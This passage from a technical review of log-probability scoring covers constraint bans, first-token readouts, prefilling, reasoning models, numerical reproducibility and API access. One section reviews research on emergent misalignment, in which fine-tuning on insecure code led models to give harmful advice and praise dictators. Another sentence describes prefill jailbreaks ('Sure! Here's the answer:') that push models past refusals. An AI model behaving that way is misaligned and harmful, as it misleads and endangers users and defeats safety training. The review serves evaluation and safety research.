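The model used a banned word more often when that word was more probable without the ban. Rana fitted a logistic curve, P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76·P₀)), where P₀ is the word's probability without the ban. The curve rises from 5% at P₀ = 0 to 45% at P₀ = 1, so the ban works more than half the time even for words the model would otherwise be nearly certain to use.

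The curve fits the five averages well, with an R² of 0.93. For single answers, McFadden's pseudo-R² is only 0.165. This statistic measures how much the curve improves the log-likelihood of the data over always predicting the overall average.

Both numbers are easy to misinterpret. A curve with two free parameters will often pass close to five points, especially when each point averages over at least 146 prompts. The pseudo-R² is low, but no forecast based on the table could have scored much higher. Someone who knew the five percentages exactly, and nothing else about the prompts, would score about 0.16, because when the chance is 44%, a single answer is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss.

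We therefore can't tell from the low value whether prompts with the same baseline differ, but other results show that they differ greatly. In the highest group, the greedy answer under the ban contained the forbidden word for 438 prompts and avoided it for 465. The ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.19 on the first set and 0.90 on the second. The 44% is thus roughly an average of prompts on which the model usually breaks the rule and prompts on which it rarely does.

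P₀ can't distinguish these two kinds of prompt, but P₁, the word's probability with the ban in place, can. For one-word answers, P₁ nearly equals the violation rate, apart from what top-p sampling discards, and computing it takes one more pass per spelling. P₀ is useful mainly for estimating how often a whole class of bans will fail.

Rana also reports that, at equal baseline probability, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes. Part of this gap follows from defining failure as a greedy answer that contains the word, because prompts where the probability fell less are then more likely to count as failures. For example, if two prompts have a baseline of 0.95 and the ban leaves the word at 0.90 on one and 0.10 on the other, the first will count as a failure and the second as a success.

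Rana acknowledges this but argues that it doesn't explain why the effect changes sign for improbable words. When the baseline was below 0.2, the ban *raised* the word's probability by an average of 0.41 in failures. Much of this also follows from the definition of a failure, since a word that starts below 0.2 usually has to gain probability to become the model's top answer. The definition doesn't guarantee any such failures, but there were 62 among the 1,004 prompts.

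Counting every prompt, whatever its outcome, avoids the problem. Naming the word in the ban raised its probability at least slightly on about 410 of the 2,500 prompts (16%). We would expect this from contextual entrainment, the boost in probability that words get from appearing earlier in a prompt.

### First tokens and written answers

The score can fail to predict the model's answer in more ways when the reply is longer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared two methods of reading a multiple-choice answer from six instruction-tuned models. One took the option letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply. The other let the model write its reply, then used a trained classifier to identify the option it chose. On 414 questions about public opinion, the two methods disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter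 version.

Refusals caused much of the disagreement, but far from all. Llama2-7b-Chat refused to answer up to half of the opinion questions. It also refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, although the probabilities of the answer letters still produced a score. Clearer instructions about the format generally reduced the disagreement, but giving an example did not. When the prompt contained the sample answer "Answer: C", Llama2-70b's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

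Similar accuracy can hide a good deal of disagreement. These are the results for three of the models on MMLU:

| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama2-70b-Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |

Mistral's two accuracies differ by less than a point, but its two answers differ on about one question in seven. The disagreement matters to a researcher who wants to know what the model will tell a user about a particular question, though it might not matter to one who only wants to rank models.

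A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found a more mundane cause of the disagreement. Gemma-7b usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token. Its first-token accuracy on MMLU was 30.2%, while its written answers were right 50.8% of the time. Reading the third token instead made the choices slightly more consistent, though still less so than the written answers. All of these models are now old, and we can infer little about current ones from the size of the disagreement. But any model that opens its reply with something other than the answer will cause the same problem.

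### Writing the opening for the model

One remedy is prefilling, in which the program starts the model's reply with a phrase such as "My answer is:" and reads the next token. The car-wash experiments did this with the "Final:" anchor.

In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two faults that prefilling might fix. The most probable first token may not be an option letter, or it may be a letter that means something else, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". They tested eight instruction-tuned models on 14 benchmarks, with and without the opening "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". For some of the models, they also checked how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a valid letter. The table gives the results for MMLU.

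| Model | Top token is a valid letter | With prefilling | Accuracy, letters only | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B would have started with a letter on fewer than one question in ten, yet comparing the probabilities of the four letters still gave the right answer 63% of the time. The ranking among improbable tokens can therefore carry a lot of information about what the model knows, but it doesn't always. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 72.1% with prefilling. Even with prefilling, Phi-4's top token was not a letter on most MMLU questions.

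Cappelletti and colleagues' results include exceptions to the gains they describe as consistent across all models and datasets. Gemma-7B, for example, fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on a test of moral choices. They also report that prefilled scores often match the accuracy of freely written answers. This is only indirect evidence that prefilling recovers what the model would have written, because the two methods can be equally accurate and still give different answers to the same question, as the Mistral result above shows.

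A much larger study of simulated opinion surveys is less encouraging. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) gave ten models descriptions of real survey respondents and had them predict each person's answers, 32 million in total. They scored the predictions with macro F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that gives every answer option equal weight. Compared with plain first-token scoring, adding the prefix "My answer is" changed the score by between −0.02 and +0.07 on the four surveys. Having the model generate an answer in a fixed format that allowed only the valid options raised it by 0.02 to 0.24. The study compared predictions with the human respondents' answers rather than the model's own free replies, so it doesn't measure the mismatch directly. It does show that fixing the opening achieves only a small part of the gain possible with a different method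 of answering.

A more basic limitation of prefilling is that it cannot show whether the model would have refused to answer. Cappelletti and colleagues took the technique from attacks on safety training, in which an opening like "Sure! Here's the answer:" gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. An evaluator who prefills an answer to a sensitive question therefore measures which option the model favours given that it answers, which is a reasonable measure of knowledge.

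### Models that reason first

Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. The final answer then depends on the reasoning as well as on the question. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes the probability of an answer y to a question x as a sum over every possible reasoning text z:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x), over all z

A score taken straight after the question is the probability that the model answers y without reasoning first. Correcting it for length or word frequency does not turn it into the probability that the model answers y after reasoning.

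Some researchers want the model's immediate answer because it takes little compute. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), which predicts from the first token whether a reply will be boilerplate, gives reasoning models an empty block of reasoning and reads the probabilities that follow. This method may work well for recognising a greeting or a refusal, but it may work less well for a problem that needs several steps. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the developers' interfaces returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so a margin is unavailable if either answer is not among them.

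Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, show how large the difference can be on a simple task. They showed seven models a sequence of letters, one at a time, and asked which of two letters had occurred more often. A typical sequence had 40 letters, split about 22 to 18. At the end, each model answered once directly and once after reasoning, from the same conversation. They measured the negative log-probability of the correct letter, with only the two letters as possible answers, so a 50/50 guess scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

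Direct answers averaged close to that value and were worse than guessing in all but the easiest conditions. Reasoning lowered the loss at every sequence length and difficulty level. Xue and colleagues also estimated how much each position in the sequence influenced the answer. In direct answers, the last few letters had far more influence than the middle ones, but after reasoning the influence was nearly even. The direct score therefore reflected a different rule from the reasoned answer, not just the same rule with more noise. A small part of the difference may come from the sampling settings, which changed between the two modes for the Qwen models.

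An evaluator can repair the score by sampling reasoning texts from the model, computing the probability of the answer after each one by teacher forcing, and averaging these probabilities, not their logarithms. Suppose that "drive" has a probability of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.02 after four samples of reasoning about the car wash, and "walk" has the rest. The mean probability is 0.735, a margin of 1.02 nats. Averaging the four margins instead gives 1.88, which would correspond to a probability of 0.87. Extra confidence in a sample that already strongly favors "drive" raises the mean margin but hardly changes the real chance of that answer. Ahnert and colleagues scored their reasoning models at the first token after the reasoning, which is this repair without the averaging, so each score still depends on the particular reasoning that the model wrote.

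This removes most of the method's appeal. In the example, each piece of reasoning almost settles the answer, so computing the answer's exact probability adds little to recording which answer the model gave. If the true probability is 0.7, a hundred samples give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.05. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning per sample, the model must generate 200,000 tokens for one question, whereas the direct score needs a single pass. For a rare behaviour with probability μ, the evaluator again needs about 1/μ samples to see it once.

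Stopping the reasoning early may save some computation. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) had five reasoning models give a trial answer after each step of their reasoning, on five benchmarks. Depending on the model, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. For most of the models, the median question reached that point between 40% and 60% of the way through the reasoning. A score taken much earlier will often reflect an answer that later changes. The first match can also overstate how early the answer settles, because a trial answer can match by luck, change, and change back.

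### A margin for misalignment

The gap between score and behaviour matters most when the behaviour is rare and harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on code with security holes made it give harmful advice and praise dictators when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect was largely absent when the same code was presented as teaching material for a security course.

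In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) scored a harmful answer under three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The base model and the model trained on insecure code both gave the answer a much higher log-probability than the ordinary instruction-tuned model did. Giordani concludes that training on insecure code wore away earlier safety training and let the base model's behaviour return. The scores fit that explanation, but two models can assign similar probabilities to one text while writing quite different things, and neither score measures how often a user would see a harmful answer.

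Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, built a more careful measure for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each of 75 questions unrelated to the training data, models already known to be misaligned wrote 96 answers, and an LLM judge rated them. Nadaf then formed pairs of one misaligned answer a⁺ and one aligned answer a⁻ of similar length, 195 pairs in total. Taking both from the same models was meant to keep differences in writing style out of the comparison. The measure is the mean margin between them:

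M = mean of [log P(a⁺ | question) − log P(a⁻ | question)]

Nadaf preferred M to the share of new answers that the judge rated misaligned, partly because the judge's scores were coarse. The judge scored alignment from 0 to 100, and anything below 30 could count as misaligned. But in one set of 2,100 answers it used only ten different scores, and more than four fifths of the answers got either 20 or 30. The misalignment rate therefore depended mostly on which of those two scores the judge gave. M varies continuously and has a gradient, so it can also show the effect of a single training step, long before any written answer changes.

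M and the judged answers ranked the two training datasets in opposite orders. Nadaf computed the direction of the first training step on each dataset and how steeply M rises along it. The rise was about 7% steeper for the insecure code than for the same code with the educational framing, and it was steeper on 69% of the questions (p ≈ 0.0001). After 375 training steps, M had risen by 39.5 nats with the insecure code and 35.0 with the educational version. Of 400 answers per trained model, however, the judge rated 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version.

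One reading is that the margin is more sensitive than the judge. Its ranking agrees with what Betley and colleagues had found, and the judged result rests on very little data. At a rate of 5%, only 20 of 400 answers are misaligned. The 400 answers came from eight questions, three of which never produced a misaligned answer from any model, while one dominated the results for every model. A reversal of a few percentage points could well be noise. The judge easily detected large effects, such as when one intervention during training reduced the judged rate from 27.7% to zero.

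The other reading is that M mostly measures something that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. A second experiment by Nadaf, which supports this reading, compared training on bad data from four subject areas with training on the same amount of equally varied harmless data.

| | Bad data | Harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the log-probability of misaligned answers | 128.2 nats | 115.2 nats |
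| New answers that the judge rated misaligned | 26.9% | 1.0% |

Harmless training produced 90% of the rise but almost none of the behaviour. The log-probability of the aligned answers also rose, and Nadaf has not identified why. On the full margin, the bad data led by only 6.3 nats. Nadaf warns against comparing figures across the two experiments, which used different questions. Even so, a lead of a few nats accompanied a very large difference in behaviour in one experiment and a small difference in the opposite direction in the other.

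The level of M can also mislead. Before any training it averaged −79 nats, so after a rise of 39.5 nats the average aligned answer is still about e⁴⁰ times as probable as its misaligned partner. On some pairs the untrained model already gave the misaligned answer the higher probability, yet none of the 400 answers it wrote was misaligned. The answers in each pair are so long that the model would almost never write either one word for word, and how often it gives misaligned answers depends on the total probability of all the others it could write.

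Nadaf also found that, in both datasets, the first step's effect on M predicted which questions' margins would move during training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. Because this predicts the margin from the margin's own gradient, it is not evidence about behaviour.

The first-step result is good evidence that the framing of the code affects the model's training, because the code was identical, but it is weak evidence that insecure code made this model behave worse. Harmless data can produce most of the rise in M, so a rise alone shouldn't count as a sign of misalignment. These results all come from one author's work on one 14-billion-parameter model. A direct test would check whether the questions whose margins move most are also the ones that start to get misaligned answers. That would require many more questions and a model that misbehaves on more than a few of them.

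## How repeatable the numbers are

Teacher forcing involves no random sampling, so a model should give the same text the same log-probability every time. In practice it varies slightly between machines, usually by a fraction of a nat per token. Rewording the question can change it by several nats, and a commercial service may stop returning it.

### The same text on another machine

Computers round nearly every number they store. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one. FP16 keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 ≈ 0.0078 apart, so the computer stores 1.0043 as 1.0078.

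Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16:

1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which it rounds up to 1.0078.
2. If it starts with 1 + 0.0016, it rounds the result down to 1. It then adds 0.0027 and rounds down to 1 again.

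In FP32 both orders give the same result. Other sums still depend on the order in FP32, but its steps are 65,536 times finer.

Many of the numbers a language model computes are sums of thousands of products. To save time, a graphics processor (GPU) splits such a sum into parts, computes them in parallel and combines the results. The split depends on the type of GPU and on the batch size (the number of texts processed together), because the software picks different routines for different workloads. The number of GPUs sharing a model also matters, because each may compute part of a sum. The resulting small differences pass from layer to layer until they reach the logits.

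Yuan and colleagues show the five most probable next tokens from two BF16 runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a margin of 0.125 nats. In the other, both had about 46.65%. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and the gaps between all five log-probabilities are close to multiples of 0.125. Probably the logits were in this range and rounding moved the one for "know" by one step.

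Under greedy decoding, a change this small can alter the next token and then everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the answers to over 90% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics test, diverged at some point across configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On AIME'24, a competition with 30 problems, the standard deviation of this model's accuracy across configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write a long chain of reasoning first, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.71 points.

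These figures overstate the problem for log-probability scores. Teacher forcing supplies the same next token whichever one the model ranks slightly higher, so a flip in the ranking can't change the rest of the text.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities directly. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16 on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei accelerator, one chip at a time. They had the models answer ten MMLU questions, each in a batch with 1 to 15 others, and ran every setup 50 times. At each position they recorded the ten most probable tokens, stopping where the answers diverged.

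For about 90% of these tokens, the gap between the highest and lowest probability over the 50 runs was below 0.01%, and for roughly 1% it reached 5%. However, about 90% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and had little room to move. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, and by similar amounts across that range. The results were much the same for all four models and all four chips, and for versions of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

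That finding applies to probabilities, but log-probabilities behave differently. Fu and colleagues found that logits varied by about the same amount regardless of the token's probability. The table shows what happens when one token's logit rises by 0.1 and all the others stay the same.

| Probability before | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.0001 | +0.100 |
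| 0.1 | +0.009 | +0.090 |
| 0.5 | +0.025 | +0.049 |
| 0.9 | +0.009 | +0.010 |
| 0.999 | +0.0001 | +0.0001 |

When noise changes a rare token's logit, its log-probability changes by nearly the same amount, even though its probability hardly changes. This matters for teacher forcing, which often scores tokens the model would rarely have chosen. The log-probability margin between two tokens in the same context equals the difference between their logits, so noise in either logit affects it, however probable the tokens are.

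As a rough guide, a margin of 1 nat between two single tokens should be safe, while one below about 0.25 nats could change sign on another machine. If two logits each move by one BF16 step of 0.125 in opposite directions, the margin changes by 0.25 nats. A swing of 5 percentage points around a probability of 0.5, about the largest that Fu and colleagues describe, changes the log-odds by 0.2 nats. Longer continuations need a larger margin because error accumulates. If two continuations have ten tokens each, with an independent error of 0.125 nats per token, the margin would typically be off by 0.56 nats, so it should be at least 2 or 3 nats before we ignore the noise.

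The six models that preferred walking had car-wash margins of 2.2 to 13.8 nats, all much larger than this variation. Averages over many items are even more repeatable, because independent errors of 0.25 nats per pair average out to about 0.008 nats over a thousand pairs.

Running the model in FP32 nearly removes the problem. Yuan and colleagues estimate that this doubles memory and running time, which is often acceptable when scoring takes a single pass. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 for each computation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Choosing a particular batch size is not a reliable alternative, because its effect may depend on the setup. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues, using a different setup, saw more with larger ones.

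### The same question in other words

Rewording the prompt has a much larger effect. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tested 11 models with up to about 4 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. They put each question into 12 templates with the same meaning, such as one that starts with "Question:" and another that starts with "Please answer the following question:". For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct letter differed by an average of 2.49 nats between equivalent prompts, which is a twelvefold difference in probability, or about 20 BF16 steps.

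The effect on a margin is probably smaller. Some of the templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, where a model is less likely to continue with any letter. This lowers the log-probabilities of all the letters together, so the change cancels when we subtract one from another.

Liu and Chu also report that the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did, in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a template can raise every logit by the same amount, which adds to the variation but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

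To explain the sensitivity, they treat the log-probability as a function of the model's internal state h and approximate it by a straight line near one prompt. The change between two prompts then has an upper limit:

|Δ log P| ≤ ‖gradient of log P‖ · ‖Δh‖

Here ‖Δh‖ is the distance between the internal states for the two prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B it grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, so the model moved equivalent prompts apart. A high limit allows a large change in log-probability but doesn't guarantee one. Still, the distances suggest which edits risk a large change. In most of the tests, typing errors moved the internal state further than synonym swaps did.

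Rewording a prompt can also have an effect even when the answer stays the same. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the log-odds of the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words. For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template lowered the contribution of the combination "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched to a wrong answer. In the paper's case studies, 60% to 80% of the important contributions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Such changes can offset one another, so the total log-odds may vary less than the individual contributions. Across 50 open models, sensitivity was lower in larger and fine-tuned models and when the prompt included worked examples.

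Scoring more questions does not correct for the effect of a prompt template's wording. Suppose a template lowers the margin by 1 nat on every question. Scoring 5,000 questions instead of 500 would make the average more precise, but it would still be 1 nat too low. We could detect the shift only by trying other templates.

Testing several phrasings of one question is also no substitute for testing more questions. In lm-eval, Biderman and colleagues estimate the uncertainty from the choice of questions by bootstrapping, which means drawing items at random from the test, with repeats, to form many simulated tests and measuring how much the score varies between them. On ARC Challenge, Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with cloze scoring, with an interval of ±2.9 points, and 72.4% with option labels, with an interval of ±2.6 points. Both intervals are much smaller than the 22.3-point difference between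 the two prompt formats.

A researcher who scores 500 questions in 12 phrasings each gets 6,000 numbers from only 500 distinct questions. The researcher should therefore keep all phrasings of a question together when resampling, and report the spread between phrasings separately. To measure a constraint's effect, the researcher should score each phrasing with and without the constraint, so that any shift common to both cancels. The car-wash study's 18 prompts per model came from only three scenarios, which is very few for a conclusion about hidden constraints in general.

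### The same service at a later date

With a commercial model, the evaluator controls neither the hardware nor the batch size, and the provider decides which numbers to return. The current options are narrow:

| Models | Log-probabilities | Alternatives per position | Scores supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning switched off | up to 20 | no |
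| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | none | no |
| Gemini 3.X | no | none | no |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. Astra and 6.1 Sol always use reasoning, so this applies to every request to them. The limit of 20 comes from the documentation of OpenAI's Java library, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*. OpenAI's interface reference, *Create a model response*, has a log-probability field for text the model writes but none for text the user sends.

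In July 2025, Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* introduced log-probabilities with up to 20 alternatives, but within about a year Google had dropped them from its newer models. When J_Kvt asked why on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. In the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users describe requests that worked one day and failed the next. Access can also return without notice. On OpenAI's forum, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.4 gave an error for two or more alternatives, and another later got 20.

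Without scores for supplied text, an evaluator can't run BLiMP on these models, use cloze scoring, or compute PMI or perplexity. The evaluator can only compare short labels, such as "A" and "B", at the start of a reply, and both labels must be among the 20 most probable tokens.

If one of the two tokens is missing from the top twenty, we can still set a lower limit on the margin. Suppose "walk" has a probability of 0.90 and the twentieth token has 0.0001. "Drive" can't be more probable than that, so the margin is at least log(0.90 / 0.0001) ≈ 9.1 nats. If adding a constraint brings the margin down to 2 nats, the constraint has reduced it by at least 7.1 nats. But if "drive" is missing in both contexts, we can't tell even the direction of the effect from the two limits.

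For a model that always reasons, the evaluator can't read the answer's probability after the reasoning. The evaluator can instead sample many answers and count them, although OpenAI's guide also rules out setting the temperature or top-p in this mode. Counting can't resolve large margins, because at 8 nats the less probable answer appears only about once in 3,000 samples.

Open-weight models avoid these limits. Hugging Face's serving program can return log-probabilities for the prompt itself if the operator turns on an option, according to the forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*. The evaluator can also keep a copy of the weights so that later runs use the same model.

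### What another group needs to know

Publishing the prompts is necessary but not enough, according to Biderman and colleagues, who ask for the exact evaluation code as well. They cite a comparison of three implementations of MMLU that produced widely different scores and even ranked the models differently. To reproduce a log-probability score, another group needs the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
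|---|---|
| Model version and tokenizer; for a service, also the date | A provider can change the model or withdraw the scores |
| Number format, software, type and number of GPUs, batch size | One BF16 step can move a margin by 0.125 nats |
| Exact template, with spaces, system prompt and any opening written for the model | Equivalent prompts differed by 2.49 nats on average in one model |
| Readout, with every spelling counted for each label | Cloze scoring and option labels can differ by more than 20 points |
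| Normalization: sum, per token, per byte or PMI | The same rule can raise accuracy on one test and lower it on another |
| Code, including how it averages the results | Averaging MMLU over questions or over subjects changes the score by several points |

Publishing the log-probability of every token for every item, along with the final score, also lets another group apply a different normalization without rerunning the model. If that group does run the model and gets different numbers, it can find the first token where they differ.

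## Reading probabilities or asking the model for a judgment

Many commercial models no longer return the probability of a text that the evaluator supplies, but anyone can ask them whether the text is acceptable. Researchers have used models that allow both methods to test whether the answer can substitute for the probability.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The table shows three ways to test whether a model prefers the grammatical one, with invented scores in nats.

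| Method | What the program compares | Scores | Preference for "has" |
|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | the log-probabilities of the two sentences | −24.0 for "has", −28.5 for "have" | +4.5 |
| Yes/No question | the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" after "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" | +2.0 for "has", +1.2 for "have" | +0.8 |
| Forced choice | the log-odds of the right number after "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" | +1.5 with "has" as sentence 1, −0.5 with "has" as sentence 2 | +0.5 (mean) |

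The Yes/No question and the forced choice are both forms of metalinguistic prompting, which means asking the model in words for a judgment about a text. The program still reads token probabilities, but for the answer, not for the sentence being judged.

This model tends to answer "Yes" and to choose "1". It would call both sentences good, so an evaluator who marks each answer separately would count one as wrong. Comparing the two sentences' log-odds removes the bias toward "Yes", and averaging over both orders removes the preference for "1". Only some of the studies below make these corrections.

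### Why researchers came to prefer probabilities

Hu and Levy gave six models four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between two last words ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judging sentences one at a time, and choosing the better of two sentences. The last two tasks used 735 grammatical minimal pairs. For each task, they compared the results from direct probabilities with those from three prompts.

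Direct probabilities gave the best results in nearly every case. Scores from prompts agreed less with the direct scores as the task and wording moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompted question is not conclusive evidence that the model hasn't learned the rule.

The third task slightly favored string probability, which was compared across both sentences in a pair, while the Yes/No question covered only one. A forced choice between the two sentences is fairer, and it improved the prompted results of every model that was above chance. The models were also weak by today's standards. Three were Flan-T5 models with at most 3 billion parameters, and the others were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

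One clear exception was Mandarin sentence pairs, where GPT-3.5 was right about 60% of the time by string probability and 80% with the forced-choice prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may be bad at scoring a Chinese sentence with no preceding text, and that the Chinese text of the prompt helped.

Two studies of English grammar show how much results can depend on the method. Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatically correct. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) summarises their results: accuracy was above chance but low, answers to a given item were unstable, and the models were biased towards "yes". In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each of the 80 sentences with a minimally different one and compared the log-probabilities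 of the two. Accuracy was at or near ceiling for all sentence types except those with one clause nested inside another, on which people were right only 47.1% of the time.

They also repeated the questions in the exact wording shown to the human participants. Two of the older models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the humans. Although the reply defended the use of probabilities, these results were early evidence that asking works in stronger models.

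In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) made the comparison on world knowledge instead of grammar. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all with 7 billion parameters. Some sentence pairs contrasted a normal event with an impossible one ("The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher"). Others contrasted a normal event with an unlikely one ("The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny").

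The six models gave the plausible sentence the higher log-probability in 93% to 97% of the pairs with an impossible event, and human ratings were higher for it in 100%. For pairs with an unlikely event involving two people, the figures were 71% to 82% for the models and 95% for human ratings. When asked for a judgment instead, Falcon and MPT were at chance with every prompt. Mistral's results on the unlikely events depended heavily on the prompt. The instruction-tuned version was right 84% of the time with one forced-choice prompt, compared with 73% by log-probability, but only 46% to 61% of the time with the three other prompts. (Chance was 25% for the prompt that scored 46% and 50% for the other two.) A researcher who tried the best prompt first would have concluded that asking the model works better than reading its log-probabilities.

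Kauf and colleagues also compared the models with human judgments of sentences in context. "The girl had a little beak" is odd by itself but makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween". The log-probability of "beak" changed with context much as people's judgments did. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, log-probabilities scored 0.40 to 0.51 and prompted answers scored −0.05 to 0.30.

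The ranking of the two methods is probably right, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The human figures are averages over many people, so they can take intermediate values, while each prompted answer was a plain "Yes" or "No". A model could therefore give the majority's answer every time and still differ from the human average. The scale is also supposed to stop at 0, so the negative score suggests the calculation differed from the published description.

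The match also depended on scoring the right word. When Kauf and colleagues tested whether the canary context raised the probability more than an irrelevant one, the models passed on 90% to 99% of items when only the word "beak" was scored, but on only 76% to 84% when the whole sentence was. A model predicts the words after "beak" partly from "beak" itself, so they can be just as probable after the irrelevant context.

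### How asking caught up

To answer a question about a sentence's grammar, a model has to know the grammar, understand the question, and express its judgment as a "1" or a "2". Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call the last two requirements task demands. The term comes from child psychology, where a toddler may fail a counting test because the instructions are confusing.

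If task demands explain the poor results from prompts, the gap between prompted and direct results should shrink as models improve. Hu and Frank tested this on 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The advantage of direct probabilities was smaller in larger models. This trend was clear for word prediction but only just significant for grammar (p = 0.046). They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training. Its prompted word predictions kept improving after its direct ones had stopped, which happened early on.

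In larger models the gap can reverse. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, compared nine methods on the BLiMP pairs. These are their accuracies for four of the methods, in percent:

| Model | String probability | Same, after a statement about grammar | Yes/No question | A/B choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 79.6 | 84.4 | 73.6 | 77.4 |
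| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 77.1 | 83.5 | 88.9 | 81.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82.5 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.3 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-57B | 80.4 | 83.9 | 89.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2-57B-Instruct | 79.7 | 80.1 | 86.8 | 82.5 |

The Yes/No question beat string probability in five of the six models. Size can't fully explain the results, because the question worked badly in one Llama model and very well in another of the same size. Qwen2 did slightly better without instruction tuning, which would otherwise seem the obvious cause.

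The best models were about as accurate as one person. Ide and colleagues write that two of these results exceed human accuracy, which they report as 88.6% for a majority vote of 20 people. But 88.6% is the accuracy of individual judgments, and the majority vote was more accurate.

The third column shows a hybrid method. The program puts a statement such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence and computes the probability of the whole text, without asking the model for a judgment. This helped in every model. The statement may lower the probability a model assigns to errors, which would widen the margin according to Hu and colleagues' account, but nobody has tested this explanation.

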